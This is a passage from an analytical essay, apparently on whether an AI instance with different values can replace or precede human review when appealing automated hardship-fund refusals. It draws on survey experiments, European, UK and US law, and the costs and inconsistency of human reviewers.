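
The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points in either direction. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. The researchers think applicants may value an appeal partly because it shows respect. If so, a fund couldn't make up for removing appeals by using a more accurate model.

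The experiment leaves other explanations open. The descriptions didn't mention how well the re-review worked, so participants may have assumed that a system with many errors would also have poor appeals. Appeals also cost nothing and took no time in these hypothetical choices. Most importantly here, the reviewer was always human, so the results can't show how much of the 15.6 points would remain if the reviewer were an AI.

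People may also like the idea of an appeal without feeling better treated when they get one. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) had people contest unfavourable decisions by an automated content moderator. Compared with having no appeal, none of the several forms of appeal they tested made people think the system was fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

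The participants' written appeals help explain this. Besides disputing the decision, people objected to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. An appeal to an AI with different values would address the objection to the purpose better than an ordinary appeal does. It would not address the objection to automation, and it could make the inconsistency objection worse, because a successful applicant would learn that the same file can get opposite decisions.

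### When two AI systems disagree

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, come closest to asking about a second AI's opinion. They told 358 American adults about two AI systems that agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with each other. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers, and chose between randomly paired ways of settling the disagreement.

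Participants chose to let a human expert decide in 79.5% of the pairings that included this option, and chose a random outcome in only 27.9%. They also disliked using the first system's answer. They chose training a more complex model more often than chance, so they did not reject further automation altogether. They preferred a human expert more strongly when the stakes were high. A small extra cost usually made them less likely to choose an option, but it made no measurable difference for tumour detection, access to care plans or decisions about workers on probation.

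One option gave the person the better of the two outcomes, as opposite-profile review does if everyone appeals. Participants liked this option more when the decision granted a benefit than when it imposed a punishment, but overall they preferred a human expert.

The dislike of random outcomes is a problem for distributional pluralism. A fund that assigns files at random to strict and lenient instances may represent the public's values while using a method the public thinks unfair. However, the systems in the survey differed in their predictions, not their values. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may expect machine learning to find the best answer, which would make a random choice seem crude. People might accept a random choice more readily if they knew that the systems disagreed about priorities.

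Learning about the disagreement did not make participants think the AI was less fair overall. They rated its outcomes slightly lower, but rated its use as more appropriate by about the same amount. A fund that admits its instances disagree might therefore lose less trust than it fears, provided it has an acceptable way to settle the disagreements.

### Whether the person has to make the decision

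A fund could give an official a small role, such as monitoring the reviewing instance. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, provide some evidence on whether this would satisfy people. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment in which 223 people read about a city using AI to find illegal holiday lets. In one version, the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning letter, and in the other, a civil servant examined the AI's output and decided.

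Participants rated the version with the civil servant as more capable, benevolent and honest. Who made the decision explained about 32% of the variation in ability ratings and 18% in benevolence ratings. It also explained 24% of the variation in integrity ratings, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. This may be because people who saw the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to see the process as fair.

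Two earlier experiments found no such benefit from adding a person, but in both, the person mainly supervised the AI. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people respond better when the human makes the final decision. This is plausible, though their methods also differed from those of the earlier studies. If they are right, an official who only monitors the fund's reviewing instance would do little to make the appeal seem fairer.

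Even the civil servant scored −0.49 for benevolence on a scale from −3 to 3, while the AI alone scored −1.68. The experiment also covered only the original decision, and a human might make more or less difference on appeal.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions generally cover whether a person can review a decision, not the values the reviewer applies. An AI reviewer can't meet a requirement for human review, however different its values are, but the law may allow AI review as an extra step.

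| Law | Is AI review alone enough? | Could AI review come before human review? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | No, where the article applies | Probably, if the applicant can still easily reach a person |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | No, if the decision is significant and fully automated | Probably, on the same condition |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No | Yes, if qualified staff supervise the final decision on the complaint |
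| California's rules on automated decisions | Not for the exception that depends on human appeal, though others exist | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | No, if human review is technically feasible | Probably |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The law requires no review of individual decisions | Outside the rule |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person gives explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Yurrita and colleagues explain that the human who intervenes must have the competence and authority to change the result.

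A lender could offer an AI review first, since the article doesn't forbid an extra step. But if the lender required refused borrowers to complete that step before asking for a person, it might be accused of obstructing the right. It would be safer to let borrowers skip the AI review, or to send their files to a person automatically after a second refusal.

A city that automates decisions about public funds would often rely on a law authorising them, a case that Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not directly cover. That law must contain suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as one. Whether AI review would be enough therefore depends on the national law.

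An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its digital omnibus package. The proposal would rewrite the conditions for automated decisions and make clear that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would leave Article 22(3) unchanged, so it would not allow an AI reviewer to replace the human one.

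In Britain, where the care worker's fund would presumably operate, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, but they must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A refusal that might make the care worker lose her home is probably significant, so she could insist on human intervention even if a lenient instance had already reviewed her case.

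The Act is stricter about sensitive information, including health information. The care worker's file records that she was off sick for six weeks. If the fund bases its decision partly on that fact, it generally needs either her explicit consent or a legal basis involving substantial public interest to fully automate the decision. The fund may therefore face a legal problem before anyone appeals.

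Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. An AI with different values could prepare a second opinion for the staff. A check before the platform first acts on a post, such as Meta's, falls outside this rule because nobody has complained yet.

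A user whose post the platform removed can file one of these complaints, and so can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Staff therefore hear from people who think the platform is too strict and from people who think it is too lenient.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules normally require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions, but not if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. A business that uses only AI to review its decisions must therefore offer the opt-out or qualify for another exception, such as one for certain hiring decisions. The rules cover only businesses, so they wouldn't apply to a city's hardship fund.

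Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave people a right to appeal adverse decisions made with high-risk AI. The appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life. In 2025 the state postponed the law to 30 June 2026 while legislators argued over how to change it, so the 2024 wording may not match the duties now in force.

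Some laws require human oversight or audits without giving the applicant a right to a review. Wang and colleagues point out that New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but doesn't require employers to provide one. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain recruitment systems once its duties for high-risk systems apply, but the person overseeing a system may never look at a particular applicant's file.

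### The case for a human reviewer

A person can notice when the rules themselves don't fit a case. Suppose the care worker's £700 belongs to a disabled client who asked her to look after it. Perhaps neither profile provides for this, but an official could understand the situation and ask for proof. Yurrita and colleagues note that officials routinely interpret policy in light of individual circumstances. This flexibility matters more in public services because the applicant usually can't go elsewhere.

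An AI with broad instructions might handle the £700 just as well, so the argument is stronger when it is about authority. If two profiles give opposite but reasonable answers, somebody has to decide which should prevail. An official can do this as part of a job in which she is accountable to the city, whereas a reviewing instance only follows the profile someone selected for it. The city is responsible either way, but it can ask the official to defend her decision and remove her if she keeps deciding badly.

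Respondents to the surveys on review and on AI disagreements consistently favoured a human decision-maker. People who distrust AI might see a second AI refusal as the same institution repeating itself, particularly if both AIs run on the same model. Ploug and Holm would accept a second medical opinion from a sufficiently independent AI, but that opinion wouldn't bind the patient.

### The case against requiring one

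Human reviewers cost more and take longer than AI reviewers. Only a few of the submissions to the Australian consultation that Lyons and colleagues analysed mentioned such drawbacks. If an official spends half an hour on each appeal, 70 appeals take 35 hours, nearly a full working week. During a busy winter, an applicant could lose her home while she waits.

Humans are also inconsistent. *(De)Noise* (2024), a study of house-price estimates, reviews evidence that one person's decisions vary over time and that decisions vary even more between people, including in supposedly objective work such as property valuation. The Canadian judges described earlier disagreed widely over which refugees could have their refusals reviewed. The outcome of a human appeal could therefore depend on which official hears it, just as the outcome of an AI appeal could depend on which profile is used, and nobody has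 written down the officials' values. The fund can test a lenient profile on 1,000 old files before using it, but it can't easily do that with every official.

Human review may not improve accuracy either. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that letting people oversee an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but made the decisions less accurate. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that human reviewers may defer to the AI they are supposed to check. An official who agrees with nearly every refusal would satisfy a formal requirement for human review, but applicants would wait longer and gain little.

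Public distrust of algorithms is not universal either. Sele and Chugunova found that 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision completely. In a survey reported in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, people chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choices. Gabi Schaap's three experiments, with 841 participants, found limited evidence that people reject algorithms by default. However, these studies were about who should make a decision, and someone willing to let an algorithm make the first decision may still want a person to review a refusal.

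A human reviewer may not have different values from the AI that made the decision. An official who may correct only errors, as under Ofqual's rule, would let the care worker's original refusal stand. An official with strict views might do the same even if allowed to decide the case afresh. The laws described above give the care worker a person to complain to, and an opposite-profile review gives her a reviewer with other priorities, so it is consistent to support both.

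### Putting the AI review first

A fund could use both AI and human review. In the earlier example, the strict instance refused 70 people. If they all appeal and the lenient instance approves payment for 40, a human official has to review only the other 30. At half an hour each, that takes her 15 hours, instead of 35 for all 70.

The saving depends on letting the lenient profile settle every disagreement in the applicant's favour. Meyer and colleagues' respondents would probably prefer an official to decide those 40 cases. The fund could arrange this by running both profiles on every application, but the 30 people refused by both would still not have had a human decision. Those with a legal right to a human decision could ask for one, which would bring the official's work back to as much as 35 hours.

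The extra AI stage could also discourage people from appealing further. If half of the 30 people refused twice gave up, the human reviewer would see only 15, and those who gave up might include some of those least able to argue their case. Automatically sending her every case refused twice would prevent this. She should be free to pay an applicant whom two AI instances have refused, and the fund would need to check that she sometimes does.
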